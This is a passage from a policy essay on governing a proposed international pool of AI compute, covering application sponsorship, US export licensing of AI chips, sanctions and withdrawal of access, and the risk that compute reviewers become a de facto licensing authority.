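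The rules could require governments to give written reasons for any refusal, perhaps within 60 days, after which the applicant could go straight to the reviewers. This would work well against officials who ignore applications but less well against deliberate discrimination, because a government can cite "national security" in every refusal. The reasons would still help the approving body notice patterns, such as a government sponsoring 40 of 50 applications from state universities but only 2 of 30 from private ones. Applicants should not need a refusal before applying directly, because the request itself could be dangerous for a dissident.

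An alternative sponsor would be more useful for exiles. Germany could sponsor a foreign researcher who lived and worked there, and its courts could punish any misuse of the model. A stateless researcher could likewise apply through the country where they live. Sponsorship by residence would make more sense than by nationality, because the country of residence could enforce the rules. The body should also look at who owns a company, or companies would move their registered offices to the most lenient state. Some governments might still avoid sponsoring another country's dissidents for fear of a diplomatic dispute. A university association or UN agency could vouch for these applicants instead, but it could not prosecute anybody, so the applicants' models should stay at the computing centre.

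An international team would need only one lead sponsor, preferably the country where the team will keep the model. The other governments could send the reviewers evidence of a danger but not stop the application by themselves. The lead sponsor would take on more responsibility, so it might reasonably ask the team's other institutions for a share of any compensation it had to pay.

The US and Chinese governments would probably not accept direct applications for the largest training runs, where their security concerns are most serious. The body could show them applications from their own companies and give them 30 days to object, as long as the reviewers decided whether an objection was justified. There is much less reason to let governments object to a run as small as the hospital's, and the body should never send a refugee's application to the government the refugee fled.

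## What does export licensing show about political influence?

Governments already decide who may have advanced AI chips when they license exports. American officials consider what the chips can do, who will use them and for what purpose, much as a body approving workloads would. But since 2025 the US government has changed its policy on chip exports to China several times, for reasons that have included trade talks and a share of the revenue.

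### How officials decide on a licence

Export licences cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Suppose an American supplier wants to sell 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips to a data centre in Malaysia. It first finds the chip on the control list of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. It then checks whether the chip needs a licence for Malaysia, and whether the buyer or the planned use is restricted. A chip that can be exported to Germany without a licence may need one for Malaysia, and a sale to a Chinese-owned buyer may need one in any country.

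BIS normally sends the application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to respond. If the departments disagree, the case can go through several committees and finally to the president. A 1995 executive order gives the agencies 90 days, not counting some delays, to settle an application or refer it to the president.

Officials also follow a review policy that sets their starting point. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant must give them a strong reason to grant it. Case-by-case review starts with no presumption. A new presumption can reverse the result of hundreds of applications, even if the chips and buyers stay the same. In October 2023, for example, BIS introduced a presumption of approval for some semiconductor products that faced foreign competition, according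 to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, Western governments made some of these decisions together. From 1950 to 1994, the Paris-based Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) kept shared lists of goods that its members would not freely sell to communist countries. By the end it had 17 members, including the United States, Japan and most of NATO.

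A company that wanted to sell a sensitive computer to a Hungarian steelworks had to persuade its own government to ask CoCom for an exception. The government described the computer, the buyer and the intended use, and any other member could block the sale. (Members could license less sensitive items themselves.) The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose has a similar procedure but gives only two governments a veto.

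After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States refused to agree to most exceptions for Soviet buyers for almost a decade. The reason was political, since the invasion had not made any particular computer more dangerous, but Washington announced the policy openly and applied it to everyone's exports. European governments were more suspicious of individual American objections, which they thought sometimes helped American companies. Because CoCom worked in secret, that suspicion was hard to prove or disprove.

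The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. Its 42 members, which include Russia but not China, agree on control lists by consensus and inform each other about certain sales and refusals. Each government decides on its own licences, and no member can veto another's. According to a timeline by the industry association SEMI (2026), Wassenaar was the baseline for US chip controls until October 2022, when Washington added stricter controls of its own.

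A compute pool that copied Wassenaar would prevent one hostile government from blocking the Nairobi hospital everywhere. But each state would decide alone about the chips it controlled, and the United States controls the supply of a great many chips.

### Nvidia's licences for China

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within the US export limits so that it could sell the chip in China. In April 2025 the US government told the company that the H20 now needed a licence, which stopped the sales. In July the government promised to grant licences. The following month, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling such chips in China. Donald Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent.

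Paying the US government $1,500 on the sale of a $10,000 chip does not reduce any danger the chip poses in the wrong hands. The payment may also have been unlawful, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications. Officials defended the sales by arguing that the H20 was outdated and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. They may have been right, but those reasons would equally justify allowing the sales without a payment.

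In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent going to the United States. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption of denial for these sales with case-by-case review. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent American laboratory to test samples of the chips in the United States. The buyer must keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users with ties to eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

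Other conditions protect American customers. The exports must not delay any American order, and the total shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. BIS argues that this cap also serves security because it keeps China's computing capacity below America's. But if Nvidia sold twice as many H200s in the United States, the cap would double too, regardless of what Chinese users could do with the chips.

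By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) took these figures from a congressional committee's report. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, although the Pentagon has identified both companies as having ties to the Chinese military. BIS replied that applicants had to meet significant extra security requirements. Nvidia said it had made only limited shipments and had since stopped shipping. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also cited a "paucity of orders" from China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

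### Licences for renting chips

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips often rented them in South-East Asia instead. In mid-November 2026 BIS released a rule to stop this, which took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre abroad that gives certain foreign companies a large amount of computing power. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, as well as Macau.

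The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, this is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 H100s are enough to exceed the limit. At half their rated speed, they perform

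758 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 3.75 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second,

which adds up to 10²⁴ FLOP in about 31 days. A Chinese company just below the limit could therefore carry out the largest run that Scher and colleagues would allow every month, without an American licence. Even so, the limit is less than half of what the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive each year without one. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule and has now repealed it.

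The limit covers linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's chips across several buildings. How to count several small customers is less clear. Twelve Zimbabwean companies with projects as large as the hospital's would use 768 H100s in total. Katten advises operators to add up the compute of each customer group, whereas WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes counting all the restricted companies' access together.

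A Kenyan subsidiary of a Chinese group counts as Chinese under the rule. The licence requirement also covers any non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies it with models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Suppliers must ask data centres how they check who owns their customers. If a data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes the supplier knows about a restricted use. A data centre that later starts serving a large Chinese customer needs permission even for chips it already has.

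The right to use the same chips now depends on how a company gets access to them.

| How a Chinese company might get to use 1,000 H200s | What the US rules require |
|---|---|
| Buy them for a data centre in China | A licence, decided case by case on the January terms |
| Buy them for its own data centre in Kenya | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Rent a small part of a large data centre in Kenya | A licence for the supplier or operator, decided case by case |
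| Rent them in Kenya only to recommend products to shoppers | No licence, but the supplier must report to BIS |
| Rent them in Texas | No licence under the November rule |

The Texan exception is defensible because American officials could inspect the data centre or order it to stop. It is harder to see why a Chinese company should get a licence more easily for chips in China than for chips in Kenya.

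### Who is exempt?

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. BIS says these countries present a higher risk that the chips will be diverted. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the commerce secretary can add other countries. But recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States don't need this licence, provided the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

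A Malaysian university would therefore need a licence for its own small cluster, while an American cloud company could fill a data centre next door without one. There is a security reason for this difference, because the US government can punish an American parent company more easily if the chips disappear. But the difference also gives American cloud companies an advantage over Malaysian ones that might have equally good security. If the concern is diversion, a Malaysian company should be able to earn the same exemption by passing inspections.

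For the United Arab Emirates, BIS has a list of approved recipients instead. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) names eight American companies on it, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, but not Anthropic. BIS also approved two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, for 270 days from July, after which they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list. Other Emirati companies can apply, and BIS considers their record of compliance. That is fairer than a closed list, but the companies BIS named in advance still have an advantage.

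The exemption for recommender systems depends on what they are used for. It covers tools that only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as those used by online shops and social networks, and excludes anything that generates text, images or software. Such tools are probably less dangerous than a powerful general model. But the same chips could train such a model equally well, so someone would have to check that the operator did not switch them to other work. Katten also noticed that the rule's preamble seems to contradict the exemption, because it says operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days.

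Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the limit have the same 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its H200 applications took more than half a year. If BIS is equally slow, a data centre that applied on the first day might have to cut off its customers before it received an answer.

BIS may also lack the authority for parts of the rule. It previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it supported a bill in Congress to extend its powers to remote access. The House passed the bill in January, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. BIS now says that a 2023 rule already covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half the compute. It wants companies that broke this rule to report themselves, which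 will be unwelcome to those that relied on its earlier advice.

The government defends the rule as a "logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A ban on buying chips achieves little if the same company can rent them across the border. This is a good argument for the rule, but not for every exemption in it.

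### The dispute between the Treasury and Commerce

The November announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS, which had to issue and enforce the rule, was telling the public that others had written it. Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called this unprecedented, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*.

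US departments quarrelled over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers and that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on television that the Treasury, State and Defense had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list. "Commerce has the pen," he said, according to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can normally add a company to the main list by majority vote. If Bessent was right, three of the five already agreed, but Commerce's support mattered because it chairs the committee and publishes the list.

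The quarrel became public just after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, following scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was reportedly close to Huang, and critics suspected him of protecting Nvidia. A person familiar with BIS's investigation of Megaspeed denied that Nvidia had intervened. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, the Commerce and Justice Departments also pointed out that Commerce had opened the investigation in 2024 and that officials had inspected Megaspeed in person in June 2025. Megaspeed has denied sending chips to China illegally. The public evidence proves that there was a delay, but not that it was a favour to Nvidia.

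Trump suggested another explanation, that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. Rush Doshi, who advised the Biden administration on China, thinks the Huang scandal drove the new rule. The scandal probably affected the timing, but it cannot be the whole explanation because Congress had been discussing remote access long before it. BIS issued the rule without first asking for public comment, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule already applies to companies, which have 60 days to comment.

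### China's response and the use of licences in bargaining

China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* reports that the commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and third countries, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Both ministries said the rule went against what Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed.

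Beijing has reason to think that pressure can change American export controls. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to any firm at least half owned by them. At the time, China was introducing export licences for rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need. Within weeks, the two governments agreed to suspend both measures, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspended For One Year Following U.S.-China* (2025). Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) states that the American suspension was due to last until 9 November 2026. The subsidiaries had not become safer in the meantime, but a lack of rare earths might have forced American factories to stop, and a government can reasonably treat that as a security problem too.

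Political influence is therefore not always improper. A government may refuse all sales to a hostile country, or accept some risk to avoid a dangerous trade war, as long as it says so and treats similar companies alike. The H20 payment is much harder to justify, because Washington's 15 per cent did not depend on the buyer's conduct. An approving body could forbid such payments and require its reviewers to base each decision on the workload and the applicant. It could also refuse to reopen a case without new evidence about either one, so that a trade deal alone could not reverse a decision on the hospital's run. Governments could still bargain over the general rules, but the result would apply to every applicant.

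## Could access be withdrawn as a sanction?

An approving body could also punish a country by refusing all its workloads, however harmless. Suppose Kenya hid 1,000 AI chips from the inspectors. Cutting it off from the pool would have an obvious purpose, because any compute it received could support whatever it was doing in secret, and the threat of losing access might persuade it to declare the chips. Now suppose Kenya had declared every chip but invaded a neighbour. Its hospital's lung model would be as safe as before, so by refusing it the body would be using access to compute to enforce rules about war.

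Some misconduct is unrelated to the limits on AI but still depends on the compute. In 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Smith told Microsoft staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. According to Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025), several human-rights groups called this a positive step and urged Microsoft to re-examine its other contracts with Israeli authorities and suspend any service that contributed to abuses. An approving body could similarly withdraw permission for the workload involved without punishing the rest of the country.

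### Denying chips to countries that do not join

Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-member countries would face a presumption of denial. A country that ran large numbers of chips without supervision could expect pressure from the members, starting with measures such as economic sanctions. If there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, members could sabotage or bomb the hardware as a last resort.

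Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would check the work. If Kenya did not join, the hospital could presumably train its model in a German data centre, with Germany filing the application. But the notes published by If Anyone Builds It suggest that members could also ban outsiders from renting chips.

MIRI argues that the coalition's terms would make most countries want to join. Members would get access to its compute for beneficial uses, and poorer members would get technical help and pay less of the cost. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services, so their companies could not profit from ignoring the limits. Their existing chips would gradually break or become outdated, and they would struggle to make new ones because few companies can produce the necessary machines and memory.

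This is fairly convincing for a country that has few chips and trades heavily with the United States or China, but less so for a government that wants a dangerous technology badly enough. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea as an example of how to treat such countries, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. A country might also refuse to join simply because it would have no vote. Denying it unsupervised chips would still make sense as a safety measure, but banning its hospitals from using supervised ones would serve only to pressure its government.

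Members could also lose access. A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could require the government to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable during that year.

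War and human-rights abuse are not grounds for any of these penalties. But the American or the Chinese inspector could quietly turn away every run from a country their government wanted to punish. The two governments would be much safer from punishment, because the council decides by consensus and each could block a finding against itself.

### Russia's exclusion from CERN

The particle physics laboratory CERN ended its cooperation with Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine, a reason unrelated to how Russian physicists used its machines. The cooperation ended almost three years after the invasion began in February 2022. In June 2022, its council decided to stop cooperating once the existing agreements ran out. According to CERN (2023), such agreements normally last five years and renew automatically unless one side gives at least six months' notice. The agreement with Belarus expired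 on 27 June 2024 and the one with Russia on 30 November 2024.

The council aimed the measure at institutes. Its resolution, quoted in World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*, did not affect Russians who worked for institutes in other countries. About 90 Russians moved to such institutes and could continue their research, according to a CERN spokesman in Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*. The Swiss Times' *Cern ends cooperation with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024) reported that fewer than 350 scientists still belonged to a Russian institute just before the deadline, and that most of them did not live in Geneva.

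CERN treated the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, differently. The institute is an international organisation and had 16 member countries, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*. Before the war, roughly 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN, and several hundred of them belonged to the Dubna institute. CERN's council decided not to end its agreement with the institute, according to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, but kept the restrictions it had imposed in March 2022. Under these restrictions, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), the two organisations removed each other's observer status, cancelled joint conferences and barred each other's scientists from their committees.

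A compute pool could face the same problem if it had a regional centre in a country that went to war. Closing the centre would also punish its other members. CERN's compromise kept the research going and ended most ceremonial activities, but it let a large institute in Russia keep its access to the laboratory.

The exclusion was mainly a way for CERN to condemn the invasion without expelling people immediately. It did not end the war, and CERN could hardly have expected it to. The harm was tolerable because no patient depended on a Russian physicist's access to a particle accelerator. If a compute pool did the same, Russian hospitals might have to switch off models they used every day.

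### Banks and SWIFT

Exclusion from SWIFT can hurt ordinary people. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that runs the network banks worldwide use to send each other payment instructions. In March 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks on the European Union's sanctions list, as EU law required. The EU wanted to put pressure on Iran over its nuclear programme. SWIFT reconnected most of the banks in 2016, after Iran accepted limits on the programme.

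Iran's oil exports fell sharply in 2012, but an EU oil embargo began the same year, so it is hard to tell how much cutting Iranian banks off from SWIFT contributed. The reconnection is better evidence that this kind of sanction can work, because it gave Iran something concrete in return for an agreement. But the United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. SWIFT then suspended some Iranian banks again, although the EU still supported the agreement. A shared institution may therefore have to follow a powerful country's policy even when the governments that regulate it disagree.

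After Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks from 12 March 2022, ten days after the decision. It initially spared Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank, because European countries used them to pay for Russian gas and oil. Sberbank lost its connection that June. The exemption protected the countries that imposed the sanction, and an approving body's members might likewise exempt workloads that benefit them.

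### Losing Microsoft's services

In February 2025 Donald Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

Microsoft (2025) confirmed that the process had ended in "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services", but said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), a Microsoft executive, Hugh Milward, told British MPs that the court had made the decision, and compared this to Parliament deciding which of its own members can use email. The MPs were not reassured, since the court would have had no reason to disconnect its own prosecutor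 without the sanctions. Both accounts can be true. If the court disconnected Khan to protect its other staff, then a threat to the supplier was enough to end his access.

Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, in July 2025, days after the EU sanctioned the refiner. Nayara complained that it could not reach its data and sued Microsoft in Delhi. Microsoft restored the services within about a week and said it was talking with the EU about keeping them running. Neither India nor the United States had imposed these sanctions. A company that operates in many countries may follow the strictest country's sanctions, at least until its lawyers determine what it is required to do.

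On 9 October 2026 the United States extended its sanctions to the whole International Criminal Court (ICC), with what Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions against the ICC*, describes as a six-month ultimatum. If the court has not addressed US concerns within 180 days, American businesses and banks will no longer be able to deal with it, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026). Licences allow many ordinary transactions, such as rent and utilities, until April 2027. A separate licence, with no end date, lets American companies keep supplying office software, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), which relays a Dutch newspaper's report.

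### Why a stronger threat encourages rivals

According to Ad Valvas' *Universities rethink their digital autonomy*, the court had already begun to leave Microsoft, replacing its office software with openDesk, a German product, and Dutch universities now want a "digital survival kit" in case they lose their own American services. Russia likewise started building an alternative to SWIFT in 2014, after Western politicians suggested disconnecting its banks over the annexation of Crimea.

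If a compute pool held most of the world's chips, its threat to cut off a country's access would be much stronger, but other countries would also have a stronger reason to protect themselves. Suppose a country gains $10 billion a year from the pool, and its own chip supply would cost $3 billion a year, mostly for factories and engineers. If it could replace 60 per cent of the pool's compute elsewhere, a cut-off would cost it $4 billion, so its own supply would be worth paying for only if it thought the chance of a cut-off was above 75 per cent a year (3 ÷ 4). If the pool held nearly all advanced chips, a cut-off would cost the full $10 billion, and a 30 per cent chance would be enough. If five such countries split the $3 billion, each would pay $600 million, and a 6 per cent chance would be enough for them to want a rival pool.

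Losing access to the pool would harm most countries far more than losing office software, since chips are much harder to replace. MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined the coalition, outsiders would find it virtually impossible to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. In that case, the coalition's own leading members would be the countries best able to build a rival pool.

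Each time the body punished a country for something unrelated to AI, it would give other countries another reason to build a rival pool. That pool would probably be unsupervised, which the agreement is supposed to prevent. This is the best argument for limiting sanctions to breaches of the compute rules, even for people who want an aggressor punished.

### Limits on the power to cut countries off

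A treaty could allow access to be withdrawn only on listed grounds, such as hiding chips, obstructing inspectors or using compute for a purpose the permission excludes. If Kenya did none of the things listed, its workloads would continue whatever else its government did.

The serious objection is that the body might keep supplying a government that was committing atrocities. It could reduce the problem by refusing that government's military and police workloads and applying any binding UN Security Council sanctions. The Security Council's five permanent members could still veto sanctions against themselves, which is unfair, but a compute council that judged wars would probably be just as divided and would have less time for AI.

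| What Kenya does | What stops at once | What stops after notice | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides 1,000 chips | All Kenyan training runs | Other Kenyan workloads | The hospital's finished model and other essential services |
| Uses a translation model to track dissidents | The responsible ministry's access | Nothing more, if the government cooperates | Everyone else's workloads |
| Invades a neighbour | Military workloads | Nothing, without UN sanctions | Civilian workloads |
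| Prosecutes an American official | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |

A two-thirds vote would make it harder for one government to use the list as a pretext. It would not help a small country that had offended a large alliance, so an independent panel should first have to confirm the breach. Excluding the accused state from the vote is sensible in a council of 36, but in a council of two it would leave the accuser to decide alone.

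How much notice the body gives before withdrawing access has to depend on how dangerous the workload is. CERN's scientists needed time to find new jobs, and a hospital would need time to move its model. But in 180 days, 1,000 hidden H100s running at half their rated speed could perform about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than seven times the limit Scher and colleagues propose for a single run. The body should therefore be able to suspend training immediately, but it should give several months' notice before stopping anything else.

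If hospitals and services already in use are exempt from a withdrawal of access, the body's contracts should oblige operators to keep serving them and protect operators from penalties for doing so. A cloud company that is only permitted to serve a Kenyan hospital can still decide that the legal risk is too high. Inspectors would also have to check that an exempt hospital was not running the army's software.

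The state where the chips are located could ignore these rules and order the data centre to disconnect a foreign user. The treaty could forbid this, but the ICC's experience suggests that a friendly host is not enough to protect access. The Netherlands has an agreement to host the court, but the pressure comes from the United States, which supplies the court's software and influences its banks. EU law can forbid European companies to obey foreign sanctions, but IO+'s *New U.S. sanctions against the ICC threaten European sovereignty* (2026) doubts that a European fine would deter a Dutch bank as much as an American one. A pool would have the same weakness if it relied on American chips and software, and the US remote-access rule already applies to data centres abroad.

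Practical precautions might therefore protect users better than promises. The pool could divide its chips equally among four countries and keep copies of every essential model in at least two. One host could then remove only a quarter of the capacity, and the others could take over essential services by postponing some training. The pool could also buy only software that keeps working without contact with its supplier. Milward told MPs that Microsoft already offers a service that can run some types of work while disconnected for a time.

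Scher and colleagues mention the option of kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's large clusters. These might deter either country from leaving the agreement, but they would also let one government end service to every hospital in the other country without a vote or a day's notice.

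## Would the reviewers become the licensing authority for all advanced AI?

A body that controlled nearly all advanced chips could cut off a country, and it could also stop anyone from building a particular AI system. Suppose the pool contains almost every large cluster and runs jobs above a set size only if the reviewers consent. If building an advanced system requires such a job and the reviewers refuse, nobody can build it. Their consent would then function as a licence, even if the treaty never mentioned licences.

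The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes close to making this licensing role explicit. Developers who break its training limits without the technical body's authorisation are presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Read literally, this would include a hospital that started training its lung model a week before the inspectors approved it.

### Where the argument could fail

A developer the reviewers turned down might find chips outside the pool. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents and the pool held 95 per cent of them, the remaining million, working together at half their rated speed, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 34 minutes and repeat the largest training run of 2025 in about 12 days. The reviewers would have little control over anyone who could rent those chips. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips as well as their share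 of the total. If the remaining million were instead scattered around the world in groups of 16, the reviewers would have almost complete control, at least until developers learned to train across slow connections.

A high threshold, such as Belfield's 10²⁶ FLOP, would exempt the hospital and most other users from review. It would do little for frontier developers, because the reviewers would still decide which of the most capable systems went ahead.

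A rival pool would give refused developers another place to apply. But if the pools competed for developers, their reviewers might approve runs they had doubts about. And if the pools' governments agreed on common rules, the second pool would refuse the same runs as the first.

Approval by default would also help, because reviewers could no longer block a system by ignoring the application. It would help less if reviewers could withdraw the default themselves, as the Director-General presumably could with the exception for medical technology.

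A treaty to prevent superintelligence would have to close most of these gaps, because a reckless developer could use them as easily as a harmless one. It could hardly close them without also giving the reviewers power over harmless systems.

### A limit that has to keep falling

The reviewers' control could also grow as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the ceiling on training would have to fall threefold every year to keep the strongest permitted model equally capable. After t years it would be

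10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP,

or about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. The paper says that the size of cluster that needs monitoring would have to shrink at the same rate. The table assumes that the level for approval would too.

| Years after the start | Ceiling on training (FLOP) | Approval needed above (FLOP) | Largest unmonitored cluster (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 5.3 |
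| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 4.1 × 10¹⁹ | 0.07 |

The hospital's training run would need approval at first and would exceed the ceiling in less than three years. After five years, a single H100 running at half its rated speed would cross the threshold for needing approval in under a day, and a good gaming computer would be powerful enough to require monitoring. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be morally wrong to try.

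This is one of their main reasons for restricting research into better algorithms. If the restrictions slowed progress to, say, 1.3-fold a year, the ceiling would still be 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP after five years, and the hospital could still apply. But officials would then control research as well as training. They could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations.

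Lowering the ceiling is mission creep if officials use it to prohibit abilities that the treaty originally allowed, but not if it only keeps the same dangerous abilities out of reach. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which is happening, because both appear as a lower FLOP limit.

### Wider powers without a vote

Most of these changes would not need a vote. The draft's wording is not entirely consistent, since one article lets the technical body "propose" changes to technical definitions while others let it make them. A change would apparently stand unless the United States or China vetoed it. The Director-General's emergency changes need both governments' approval after thirty days, but the draft doesn't specify whether the Director-General could reissue the same change on the thirty-first day.

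The technical body could also redefine which research is restricted and extend the rules to kinds of AI that hardly use AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may already be too broad and might need refining to exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. Because the limits would depend partly on the body's tests of new models, its staff would provide much of the evidence for widening their own powers. This is hard to avoid because few other people could test the models.

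The purpose of the limits could also change. Scher and colleagues want to lift them once researchers can build superintelligence safely, but suggest that world leaders may first want progress on other problems, such as unemployment. Limits meant to prevent human extinction could then stay in force because of unemployment.

### Licensing in the United States

The US government has come close to licensing advanced AI without a pool of chips or a licensing law. It spent the summer preparing a voluntary framework for reviewing models before their release. In late July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear which models the framework would cover and whether it was truly voluntary. The government had still not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026) described it as a de facto licensing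 system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

Companies have a reason to treat the framework as compulsory. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June makes this threat credible.

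The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that no statute or fixed threshold limits this power. It worries that a president could punish a company because its model was "too woke" or spread what the government considered misinformation. It gives no example of officials blocking a model for its opinions.

### When a safety review covers opinions

China's review has covered political content from the start. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The accompanying technical standard lists incitement to overthrow the state as a risk, alongside violence and discrimination. A model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions that its developer has marked for refusal, and these must cover the political risks.

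The Chinese example shows how easily one test can serve both safety and political purposes, since the reviewers would need only a different list of questions. It is not an example of a safety review gradually becoming political, because the Chinese government openly chose to include politics.

In July 2025, Donald Trump issued a much narrower order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so its idea of neutrality is disputed. A developer who refuses to comply may lose government contracts but can still train the model and sell it to everyone else. If the reviewers of a compute pool applied the same test, a developer who failed it could not build the model at all.

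Giving both the United States and China a veto could force developers to satisfy the political preferences of both, rather than cancelling those preferences out. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, either country could demand changes before training began. A Chinese inspector might object that a model criticised the Communist Party, and an American one that it favoured diversity programmes.

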